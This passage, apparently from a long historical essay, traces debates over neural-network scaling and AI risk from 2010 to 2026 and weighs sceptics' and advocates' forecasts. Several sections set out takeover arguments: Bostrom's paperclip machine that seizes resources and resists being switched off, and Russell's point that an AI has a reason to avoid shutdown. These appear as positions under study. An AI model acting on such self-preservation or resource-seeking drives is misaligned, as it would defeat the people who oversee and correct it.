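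Gwern first tries to explain how loss relates to ability, a question Kaplan and colleagues left open. He measures loss in bits per character, using rough, illustrative numbers. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about 5, and learning words reduces it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. People manage about 0.7. The later gains are tiny but hard to achieve. In a sentence about Janelle and her ice cream, a model that understands pronouns saves less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses between "he" and "she", though any reader would notice the mistake. Keeping track of whether a character is alive or dead saves even less. Gwern concludes that a model must deal with people, causes and arguments to gain the last fractions of a bit, and that a model that predicted text as well as people do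 would have to understand what they understand.

He admits that this never used to convince him, because a model might need more text than exists or might spend all its capacity on surface detail. When he first took an interest in AI in 2004, he thought the scaling hypothesis "smacked of numerology", but the results changed his mind.

Gwern writes that in 2010 everyone who genuinely believed in deep learning would have fitted into a moderate-sized conference room. He says the rest of the field dismissed a few diehards as deluded fanatics, including Sutskever, the roboticist Hans Moravec and Shane Legg, a founder of the AI company DeepMind. In his view, these people foresaw how the decade would go. His best example is Moravec, who in 1998 used the falling price of computing to predict that affordable machines would reach the power of a lizard's or a mouse's brain in the 2010s and of a human's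 in the 2020s.

From 2014 to 2016, eminent researchers explained why brute force could not work and why hype might bring on another collapse. They were wrong, and Gwern knows of few who admitted it or reflected on it. He calls this "authority without accountability", because such experts face no consequences for a failed forecast, so they have no reason to improve, and they speak in the same calm tone whether they are right or wrong. He compares their statements to a 1940 *Scientific American* article that told readers not to worry about an atomic bomb when the British bomb project had already begun.

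He concludes that AI researchers' forecasts carry no information about either progress or danger. He argues that they mainly want to placate the public and stay respectable, and would say the same things in public whether the scaling hypothesis was true or false, so "their comments on AI risk are meaningless".

If that premise is right, the conclusion follows, because someone who would call AI safe whether or not it was gives a listener no information by saying so. But Gwern gives little support for the premise. He names none of the experts in the passage on their bad record and quotes none of their predictions. There is also evidence against the premise, since the leading opponents of neural networks in computer vision conceded as soon as they saw the ImageNet results, which people who always say the same thing wouldn't have done.

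The argument is even weaker when it moves from progress to risk. A researcher could be wrong about whether networks improve with size but right about whether people could control a very capable one, because these are separate questions. If researchers' comments on risk really are meaningless, they shouldn't reassure anyone, but ignoring them gives no new reason for alarm.

Gwern is more careful about his own side's record than his rhetoric suggests. GPT-3 surprised him, because he had expected the improvements to run out at around 100 billion parameters, and some large models from other companies had made him think they were already slowing. He asks whether anyone predicted quantitatively that these abilities would appear where they did, and answers, "Not that I know of." He doesn't know what a model with a thousand times more computing power could do, and knows of nobody who does. Yet elsewhere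 in the essay he challenges sceptics by asking whether they had made written predictions of GPT-3's abilities, a test that supporters of scaling would also fail by his own account.

He writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second in nats, a unit about 1.44 times as large. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced the loss by roughly a quarter. If anything, the correction supports his argument, because the new abilities came with a smaller fall in loss.

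### What the measurements support without the history

The case for scaling by 2021 was really several claims with different support.

| Claim | Main support in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Larger models will have a lower loss | Measured trends, which GPT-3 had extended |
| A lower loss will bring new abilities | GPT-3 and other examples, but no quantitative forecast |
| Scaling will lead to general intelligence | Extrapolation, and the argument about the last bits |
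| Critics of scaling deserve little weight | The history of dismissal |
| Researchers' reassurances about risk are empty | The history of dismissal |

If nobody had ever scorned neural networks, the first claim would be just as strong and the next two would barely change. The history matters only when someone wants to discount other people's opinions.

Measured trends also have the advantage that new measurements can contradict their supporters, a test the story about fanatics and critics never faced. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's researchers plotted the loss of a family of models on various kinds of text. On one plot, the points lay close to a straight line from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, but the largest model, Gopher, fell noticeably off it. The researchers said that either Gopher needed more training or the trend itself was changing at that size. *From Approximation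 to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, because the slope can differ from one set of conditions to another.

Where Gwern's view of the experts did yield a prediction, the prediction was wrong. In 2020 he thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) he reported that DeepMind and Google Brain were now prioritising scaling and that several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3. He still called scaling a minority view among researchers, many of them "extremely hostile to it". But the field was not shutting the idea out, since he also mentions that the GPT-3 paper won a best paper award within about half a year, after what he remembers as mostly scoffing at first.

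### Conviction, and Bengio's advice

In remarks that Gwern quotes, Sutskever gives his own explanation of why others were slow. He says that the ideas for deep learning already existed, but the field lacked data and computing power. Once it had those, it also needed conviction that existing methods would work if given enough of both. Gwern uses this to explain why Google and DeepMind, which had the hardware and the money, hadn't built GPT-3. He thought DeepMind expected to have to discover the right algorithms one at a time. Five months after GPT-3 appeared, he knew of no comparable model from anyone else even a tenth of its size.

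This is plausible as an account of who did the work. Somebody has to pay for a very large network before anyone knows whether it will be worth the money, and people who expect it to fail won't pay. But conviction isn't evidence, since plenty of people have been convinced of ideas that failed. Sutskever's conviction also sounds less like faith when he tells the story himself, because it rests on Martens's ten-layer network and has to wait for Krizhevsky's code. His view has since shifted. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he expects another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what AI can do.

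Ng tells a similar story. He writes in his letter that he was on the fringe, and that he learned from those years to follow his convictions, "especially if you have data to support your beliefs". But the sceptic he names is Yoshua Bengio, himself a neural network researcher, who he says advised him around 2008 not to bet on scaling and to concentrate on inventing algorithms.

Bengio was one of the few researchers who stayed with neural networks when the establishment scorned them. If Ng remembers correctly, one of the heroes of the exclusion story doubted scaling when most of the field doubted both scaling and neural networks. Ng was recalling a conversation from some sixteen years earlier, and Bengio may have meant only that algorithms were a better use of a university group's time, which would have been sensible advice when graphics chips were still new to the field. Even so, Ng's account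 does not fit the story of pioneers on one side and the establishment on the other.

Bengio wasn't alone among the pioneers. By the time of the Turing Award, LeCun was saying that the field needed new paradigms. Marcus ends his 2018 paper by citing Hinton, who had told the news site Axios in 2017 that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation and thought entirely new methods would probably be necessary. Even Ng, who bet on scale, wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence: Hope or Hype?* that he expected general intelligence to come from a combination of learning algorithms "likely yet to be invented".

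The claim that neural networks were the right approach was separate from the claim that larger ones would be, and people who had been early and correct about the first disagreed about the second. Ng's diagram gave him a better reason to trust his view than the fact that others had dismissed it. A student in 2008 who trusted whoever had stood by neural networks would have got opposite answers about scaling from Ng and Bengio.

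## 2014–2022: AI risk advocates and the researchers who dismissed them

Ng and Bengio disagreed about scaling, but in 2015 both told journalists that nobody needed to worry yet about machines taking over the world. Journalists were asking because the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* the year before, and Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had given similar warnings.

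Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so making a machine more intelligent doesn't make it kinder. He also argues that some intermediate goals are useful whatever the final one is. For example, a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible will make more of them if it controls more resources and nobody switches it off. A very capable machine with a harmless-sounding goal might therefore take what people need to live and resist attempts to stop it. Bostrom did not claim that such a machine was close.

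Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, had begun raising the problem at a conference in 2013. In his version, the problem arises because researchers design AI to pursue a fixed objective, and nobody can write down an objective that covers everything people care about.

The press asked deep learning researchers whether fears about AI were justified. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) chose experts who worked on machine learning and deep learning, on the grounds that they were the most likely to know whether it was time to panic. Three years after ImageNet, researchers whom the field used to mock had become authorities on which concerns to dismiss. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, from the magazine's March 2015 issue, LeCun said human-level AI would be very difficult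 to achieve, so superintelligence was irrelevant for the foreseeable future. Bengio said his colleagues were worried about the "fear-mongering", which might put off students and investors or even provoke attacks on researchers.

### The objections and the replies

Ng made the most famous objection. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI) quotes at length an interview in which he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* gives a reason he thought evil AI was distant. Translation programs had read nearly all the text in both English and Chinese, yet they still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded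 that human learning must work very differently.

Ng kept using the comparison. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that at a San Francisco conference in March 2016, he paired it with a warning about jobs. A year later, he complained that talk of evil AI was covering up the job losses (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

Russell replied in a 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, that the right time to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. He also thought Ng's Mars analogy was wrong, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies are spending heavily on more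 capable AI. He suggested comparing AI development to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived.

Russell is right that a risk being distant doesn't settle when to start working on it. But Ng also meant that early work would be wasted, and Russell's asteroid analogy doesn't rebut that. Astronomers know what an asteroid is and roughly what it would take to deflect one, whereas in 2015 nobody knew what kind of machine a superintelligence would be.

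LeCun made a different objection, that people want power and fear death because evolution made them that way, and that engineers have no reason to build such drives into a machine. This argument doesn't depend on dates. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, made a similar one in Ramez Naam's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), accusing the pessimists of confusing intelligence with autonomy. Russell replied that a machine with almost any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody builds in such a drive, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off.

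LeCun had an answer to this reply. In a passage quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), he describes a robot that destroys everything between it and the coffee it has been sent to fetch. He says its builders would have to be extremely talented engineers, yet "extremely stupid and careless" enough to leave out any obvious safeguards. Yampolskiy objects that research shows such drives do appear, but this misses LeCun's point that engineers would contain them. Russell gives a better reply, that a superintelligent machine would already have thought of the off switch. Other obvious safeguards might fail for the same reason. LeCun and Russell therefore disagree about whether engineers can learn to control weak machines well enough before they build strong ones, and in 2019 neither had much evidence about this.

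In 2017 Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin set out a fuller sceptical case. They accepted that deep learning had made great progress, but said that almost all of it depended on large collections of examples labelled by people. The successes were in narrow tasks such as recognising images, and the programs did not repeatedly improve themselves, which some of the alarming scenarios required. The argument for existential risk, they wrote, rested mostly on "mere logical possibility". Scientists understood climate change and gene editing well enough to estimate the danger and plan a response, but they did not understand superintelligence well enough to do the same. Dubhashi and Lappin thought the chance of it "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future", and said most leading researchers agreed.

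Dubhashi and Lappin's complaint about logical possibility was fair, since nobody can prepare for everything that is possible. But they also called the probability exceedingly small, which is odd given that they said it was hard to estimate in any meaningful way. Two of their supporting facts also went out of date quickly. GPT-3, released three years later, learned from ordinary unlabelled text and could attempt a wide range of tasks.

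Yampolskiy answers the appeal to expert opinion by saying that if every mathematician believed 2 + 2 = 5, they would still be wrong. That is true, but a layman who heard that every mathematician believed something would be wise to take it seriously. Yampolskiy himself relies on expert opinion elsewhere in the paper, where he defines AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk".

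The two sides also disagreed about what experts believed. In 2016 Etzioni asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5 per cent said in more than 25 years. He called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that he had not asked whether superintelligence was a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about harm, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. "Badly" included outcomes much milder than extinction, and researchers who took the subject seriously may have been more likely to reply. Even so, the survey makes it hard to claim that experts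 as a group had dismissed the worry.

### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell and Dafoe cited a precedent from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons released by one reaction set off others. Detailed designs for reactors and bombs followed within several years.

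This precedent is closer to AI risk than the neural network story in one respect, because it concerns a technology that could kill people. It is also a good answer to experts who say superintelligence can't be built. Russell cited an example of that claim, a report from the AI100 project that said superhuman robots were probably not "even possible" and gave no argument.

The Szilard story is less useful against Ng. On 10 September 1933 nobody could have done much about reactor safety, because nobody had thought of the mechanism a reactor would use. Szilard's idea gave people something definite to work on, and they had some years to do it. Ng could accept the whole story and say that nobody had yet had the equivalent idea for AI. Russell would presumably reply that someone might have it overnight, which is a reason to watch closely and to do whatever work doesn't depend on the mechanism.

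### A student in Bengio's laboratory

David Krueger encountered both kinds of dismissal within the field. In a memoir published in 2026, he recalls a five-minute talk on deep learning that a professor gave at a summer neuroscience programme in Houston in 2009. The idea excited Krueger, but he was disappointed when the professor ended with the conventional wisdom that deep neural networks "don't work". In late 2012 he watched Hinton's online course and learned that they did work. He had thought human-level AI was probably a century away, but now he thought it might be a couple of decades away.

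He joined Bengio's group in Montreal in 2013, already worried that AI might lead to human extinction. He expected that the experts either had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to machines replacing people, or hadn't thought about it. Mostly they hadn't. When he told some labmates over drinks that a superhuman AI would "eat the earth", they looked at him as if he were crazy. He writes that talk of AI takeover was even more fringe than deep learning.

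After Bostrom's book came out, Bengio went on Radio Canada to play down the danger. He sent the recording to the laboratory's mailing list, with an article criticising an open letter on AI's risks. Krueger replied that he agreed more with "the alarmists", though not entirely. The thread drew 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger remembers Bengio saying that people had read too much science fiction, and arguing in person that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent. By about 2016, the mockery had mostly given way to polite indifference.

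Krueger also remembers his colleagues dismissing Russell as a researcher in "good old-fashioned AI", meaning the approaches that came before machine learning. If he is right, some deep learning researchers judged Russell's work by the school it came from, much as one of LeCun's reviewers had judged LeCun's. That was a poor reason to ignore Russell, because his argument concerns what happens when a machine pursues the wrong objective, however it learned to pursue it.

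All this is the recollection of one participant, who spent the next decade arguing for one side. He admits he doesn't remember the conversation over drinks well. His email is better evidence, since he reprints it. He suggests the pioneers didn't want to hear bad news just as their research was starting to succeed, which is plausible, but he can't know it.

### Who drew the parallel

Krueger's memoir puts the field's laughter at him side by side with its earlier mistake about neural networks, and he remarks on how poor the arguments against him were. He doesn't quite say that the field was wrong about him too, but readers will probably conclude that it was. His own change of mind in 2012 had a sounder basis. Neural networks worked, so he reasoned that powerful AI was probably closer than he had thought and its dangers were more pressing. That reasoning doesn't depend on whether experts had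 been open-minded about neural networks.

Gwern stated the parallel outright in 2020, when he argued that researchers who had misjudged scaling had nothing useful to say about risk. But the main replies to the sceptics did not use it. Russell and Dafoe cited Rutherford, and Yampolskiy compared doubters to climate change deniers and to tobacco companies that vouched for cigarettes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to develop the arguments for AI risk, made an earlier and quite different use of this history in a 2008 essay. He counted 17 years from Rosenblatt's perceptron to the invention of backpropagation, which he dated to 1974. The step looked so simple in hindsight that he would have guessed it took between five minutes and three days. If such a simple idea took that long, he argued, it was foolish to put off work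 on AI safety on the grounds that AI was 30 years away.

This supports Russell's reply to Ng, whether or not anyone was unfair to neural networks. But it is only one case, and a reader of the essay objected that by 2008 there were many more researchers, with far better computers and communications.

### The pioneers on the other side

The neural network story is hard to apply to this dispute because the researchers it vindicated were among the leading sceptics of AI risk. Krueger remembers Hinton, LeCun and Bengio all playing it down. Being wrongly dismissed had evidently not made them more willing to believe the next unpopular warning. Anyone who deferred to them on AI risk in 2015 because they had been right about neural networks would have stopped worrying. Hinton and Bengio later changed their minds, so the same reasoning would now lead people to worry.

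But "dismissed" is too strong for some of what the pioneers said. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"* (2015) lists Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Sutskever, Norvig and even Etzioni among the signatories. The research agenda that came with the letter warned that a system might avoid being shut down so that it could finish its task, which is Russell's point about the off switch.

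Signing the letter didn't mean that a researcher was alarmed about AI. According to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bart Selman said the letter was meant to calm public hysteria. The magazine described researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence as being in the "extreme minority". But the signatories had at least agreed that the subject was worth researching.

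Bengio, for example, held mixed views in January 2016. He told Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, that machines were still "so stupid", and that the idea of AI rapidly improving itself was "not how AI is built these days". Yet when Knight asked whether it was important to think now about the eventual consequences, he said, "Absolutely." He worried more about the misuse of AI than about a takeover. LeCun, too, said that people should think about an AI uprising and design precautions, even if it was very unlikely and very far off. A comment in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* distinguishes both men from Ng because they approved of other people working on long-term safety. Newell had taken much the same attitude to neural networks in the 1980s.

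Other prominent machine learning researchers took the danger more seriously. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer of neural networks, called Russell's concerns reasonable. Shane Legg of DeepMind expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and thought its risks would start to matter in practice soon after. Sutton told a 2015 conference that such machines would not be under human control.

Bengio told Knight that a machine would understand language when it could read a paragraph and answer any question about it reasonably, as a person would. He thought that was still far off. Language models now do it routinely. Bengio had misjudged how fast his field would move, and his reassurance depended partly on that judgement.

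### Yudkowsky and neural networks

The leading risk advocates also have an embarrassing record on neural networks. In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky mocked people who promoted neural networks as the revolutionary alternative to symbolic AI. They had been "failing", he wrote, "to produce real AI for 30 years now". In the discussion below the essay, he added, "I'm no fan of neurons". Elsewhere he argued that a network's resemblance to a brain was no reason to expect intelligence from it, because the two shared little beyond a "spiderwebby look".

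Yudkowsky thought symbolic AI would never produce general intelligence, even on a computer the size of the moon. One critic used to recall him favouring it in a Facebook discussion around 2015, but looked up the old comments in January 2026 and now calls that recollection unreliable. Yudkowsky's main point was that the failure of one approach doesn't show that its rival will succeed, or as he put it, "Reversed stupidity is not intelligence." The same principle counts against the argument from the neglect of neural networks, since an expert who wrongly rejected one idea may still be right to reject the next.

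In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yudkowsky agreed that his intuition about neural networks had been wrong. He had not expected that "just stacking more layers of transformers" (the network design behind modern language models) would lead all the way to general intelligence. He still wasn't sure that it would, but OpenAI's GPT-4, released that year, had gone further than he thought the approach could.

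Yudkowsky's defenders say the 2008 essay attacked the marketing of neural networks and never denied that they could work. Gwern says his real objection was that they were unsafe. A chapter Yudkowsky published the same year is good evidence for this. In it, he complains that neural networks are opaque, so their users have no idea how they reach their decisions. His "nightmare scenario" is a world with powerful, mature techniques that can produce a dangerous AI but can't be used to build a safe one. Gwern grants that Yudkowsky got the timing wrong, but says nearly everyone did, himself included, because the networks of 2008 were so unimpressive. Another defender suggests that if Yudkowsky had seen their potential, he would have kept quiet about it to avoid encouraging anyone.

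The last suggestion is weak because, as a critic pointed out, someone with a dangerous prediction can publish a cryptographic hash of it and reveal the text later. Nobody can give credit for a forecast with no record. The defence about timing is more reasonable, but it helps Ng just as much, since he said only that superintelligence was very far away, not that it was impossible. If a bad guess about dates counts only slightly against Yudkowsky's judgement of neural networks, it can't disqualify Ng's judgement of risk.

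Some supporters of neural networks argue that Yudkowsky's circle formed its views of AI danger while holding false beliefs about how AI would be built, so those views deserve less trust. They are partly right. Yudkowsky's plan for safe AI required a machine that rewrote itself repeatedly while preserving its goals exactly, and companies built something else. That gives some support to Ng's claim that early work would be unproductive. But the arguments about wrong objectives and off switches were never specific to one design, and the complaint about opacity applies to the systems that companies did build.

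In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel examines Yudkowsky's wider record and argues that being among the first to take an idea seriously doesn't make someone's forecasts about it reliable. A pioneer may be attached to the idea, or may have been early only because he was too confident before the evidence was in. One respondent called a mixed record "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and said such people are most useful for showing others which ideas to consider. Garfinkel largely accepts that Yudkowsky was original, but argues that people who already take AI risk seriously need to know whether the chance of disaster is 5 per cent or 99 per cent, and that originality is little help in estimating it.

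### Were the two dismissals alike?

Reviewers who rejected neural networks were judging whether a method worked, which anyone could check by running it. The 2012 ImageNet competition settled the question for image recognition. Researchers who dismissed AI risk were judging whether something would happen and how soon, and no competition could test a prediction of human extinction. In 2015 AI risk advocates had arguments, some of them good, about machines that didn't exist yet, but they had no results comparable to those in LeCun's rejected paper.

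This difference weakens the parallel, but it doesn't show that the sceptics are right. Malik and Zisserman could admit their mistake and be building better networks within a year or so. If the sceptics about AI risk are wrong and the worst happens, nobody will be able to correct the mistake. That is a reason to act on weaker evidence than a conference reviewer would want, but not a reason to think the danger more probable.

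The closer similarity is that both dismissals relied partly on limits that machines later overcame. In the 1990s, experts treated the limits of small networks on slow computers as limits of neural networks in general. In 2015 and 2016, much of the reassurance about AI risk likewise rested on what machines couldn't do at the time, such as learn without labelled examples or answer questions about a paragraph. Those arguments stopped applying as the machines improved. The success of neural networks therefore counts directly against anyone who said that powerful AI was too far off to think about. It counts much less against LeCun's view that competent engineers would keep such a machine under control, which could be right even if he were wrong about every date.

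## 2022–2026: failed predictions about limits, and dissenters who tell the same story

From 2022, sceptics of scaling predicted that larger networks would fail at particular tasks, but networks later managed many of them. Supporters of scaling now cite these failed predictions as well as the neglect of neural networks. The best-known critics of language models also cite that neglect, and present their own ideas as the ones experts have wrongly dismissed.

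### The wall of 2022

In March 2022, four years after he had warned of a wall, Marcus argued in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that GPT-3 couldn't reason about "the most basic everyday phenomena". He and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had given it a story about a thirsty person with a bad cold who absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. Marcus added that deep learning on its own struggled even with arithmetic.

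Marcus also objected that the scaling laws didn't measure comprehension and might not last, which Kaplan and colleagues had largely conceded in 2020. But he went further, writing that studies of models larger than GPT-3 showed scaling already starting to falter on truthfulness, toxicity, reasoning and common sense.

Marcus's most interesting evidence came from NetHack, a 1987 game that generates a new dungeon every time, so a player can't memorise it. At the end of 2021, in a competition that a Facebook team had helped to launch, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by three to one. A neglected idea needs this kind of win, on a test that the field itself had set, but the result did not win researchers over to symbolic AI as ImageNet had won them over to neural networks. The winner was also not the hybrid that Marcus recommends, and a game with fixed rules suits a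 hand-written program.

Some of the replies were jokes. A month later, OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from descriptions. Greg Brockman of OpenAI posted a picture it had made from the words "deep learning hitting a wall", and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, asked for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic".

### Where those limits stand

Most of the limits on reasoning have gone. Current models handle the cranberry juice story easily, and no one looks for their weaknesses in arithmetic anymore. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture,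 a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and METR estimates that it doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

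Marcus's forecasts about the business did no better. In July 2024, he wrote in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* that generative AI "will soon flame out", though he added that it wouldn't disappear completely. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

A year after that forecast, he argued in The New York Times' *How to Rethink A.I* that scaling had worked for a while but that its success was coming to an end. His example was Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had a hundred times as much training as Grok 2 and was only moderately better. But that is roughly the improvement a supporter of scaling should have expected, so the example is weaker evidence than it sounds. By the formula that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a model with a hundred times as many parameters has a loss only about 30 per cent lower,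 and the reduction from a hundred times as much computing power is smaller still.

Marcus's complaint about trust has held up much better. METR's measure counts a task as within reach if the model succeeds half the time, which isn't often enough for most work where mistakes are serious. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), Marcus called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, "genuinely impressive" but said it still made plenty of mistakes.

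Many researchers shared his doubts about scaling. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. In the survey, 76 per cent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve artificial general intelligence. The respondents had chosen to take part, so they may not represent the field. The question was also vague, because OpenAI had released its first reasoning model six months before the report, and respondents could have counted it as a current approach or a new one. No system yet matches people at everything, so the majority could still be right. But the survey took place before most of the progress that METR describes.

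### Never bet against deep learning

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, wrote that sceptics had said year after year that deep learning couldn't do some particular thing, and that events had quickly proved them wrong. He concluded that one should never bet against deep learning.

He had good examples. MATH is a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. When it appeared in 2021, the best models solved about 5 per cent of them, and its creators thought that enlarging the models alone would be an impractical way to improve. The best score reached 50 per cent within about a year and was over 90 by 2024. LeCun claimed in 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. GPT-4 could answer such questions a year later. The economist Bryan Caplan bet in January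 2023 that AI would not be getting A grades on his exams by 2029, and GPT-4 got one about two months later.

Aschenbrenner's argument has a similar moral to the exclusion story, but it is a different and stronger argument. The exclusion story is a single case from decades ago, in which mostly different people misjudged a different claim. Aschenbrenner's examples are checkable forecasts about the technology now in dispute, and several came from people who are still making forecasts about it. Someone who has repeatedly been wrong about what the next model can't do deserves less trust when making another such forecast.

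The record has weaknesses. Aschenbrenner collected the failures, and a fair count would also include the sceptical forecasts that held, such as Marcus's expectation that larger models would go on making things up. Several of the failures came from one mistaken assumption, that a network can't learn from text what the text doesn't spell out, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures would be. Optimists have been wrong too, as Hinton was in his 2016 forecast about radiologists. Aschenbrenner's own forecast, that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, is only now nearing its date, though it looks a good deal less outlandish than it did in 2024.

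The examples also come mostly from tasks with checkable answers, such as exams, proofs and programs. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

Reasoning training could plausibly explain such a gap. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. This works well when answers are easy to check. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that a system can run a program or check a proof itself, but that more often a person has to judge whether an answer was good. The Jacobian counterexample is an extreme case of an answer that is easy to check. The mathematician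 Terence Tao noted in July 2026 that it is extremely quick to verify, but that brute force would be very unlikely to find it.

So the record gives strong grounds for expecting models to pass the next supposed limit on checkable tasks, and weaker grounds for expecting the same on tasks like political judgement. It is hard to tell how much weaker. METR finds that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks. Sceptics who now place the limit at open-ended tasks have moved it again, but this time a mechanism explains why it might hold for a while.

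### What counts as scaling

Marcus doesn't accept that the predictions of 2022 failed. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) says he had attacked scaling as people then defined it, which meant using more data and computing power in a model's initial training. By November 2024 insiders were voicing similar doubts. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, said that several models seemed to be reaching the same ceiling. Marcus attributes later improvements instead to tools and to methods of searching through possible solutions that he traces to symbolic AI.

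Marcus's main example of a tool is the code interpreter, which OpenAI introduced in 2023. It lets a language model write a Python program, run it and use the result. The interpreter follows explicit rules for manipulating symbols, so Marcus counts the combination as neurosymbolic. Similarly, LeCun says that systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs".

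Marcus has a decent case on his narrow definition. Companies came to rely on more than initial training, which is some evidence that initial training alone was not enough. But he had announced that *deep learning* was hitting a wall, and a reasoning model is still a deep neural network that has learned from many examples and attempts. These systems are also consistent with what supporters of scaling had argued. Sutton had recommended both search and learning in "The Bitter Lesson," and Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast already included gains from tools.

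In mathematics, it is hard to divide the credit between neural networks and symbolic software. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two systems that combined a language model with symbolic software. One of them, AlphaProof, searched for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) presents these systems as leading successes of the hybrid approach. A year later Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard with a model that worked in ordinary language from start to finish. The symbolic part had helped, but a better-trained network did not need it, much as Sutton would have predicted. Yet when an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December 2026, the main result came with a proof in Lean.

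If critics can claim every success that involves a tool, and supporters can claim every success that involves a large network, hardly any result could count against either side. A useful forecast would have to specify what the systems companies build, including their tools, will fail to do.

### A good idea kept down

Marcus's 2025 essay goes beyond the definition of scaling to present a story in three acts about how powerful people in machine learning tried "to keep a good idea, neurosymbolic AI, down", and then vindicated it by accident. In 2022 he had openly compared the treatment of symbolic AI to the earlier exclusion of neural networks, with Hinton, the hero of that earlier story, now in the role of the establishment. He wrote that AI researchers had once tried "too soon" to bury deep learning, and that Hinton was "just as wrong" to do the same to symbols.

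Marcus can point to real hostility. In 2015 Hinton told a workshop at Stanford that believing in symbols was like believing in the aether, the medium physicists once thought carried light. He later told European leaders that putting more money into symbolic methods was "a huge mistake", like investing in petrol engines in the age of electric cars. When an economist praised Marcus's 2018 paper, LeCun replied in public that it was "mostly wrong". Marcus argues that this attitude steered nearly all the money towards neural networks and delayed useful discoveries.

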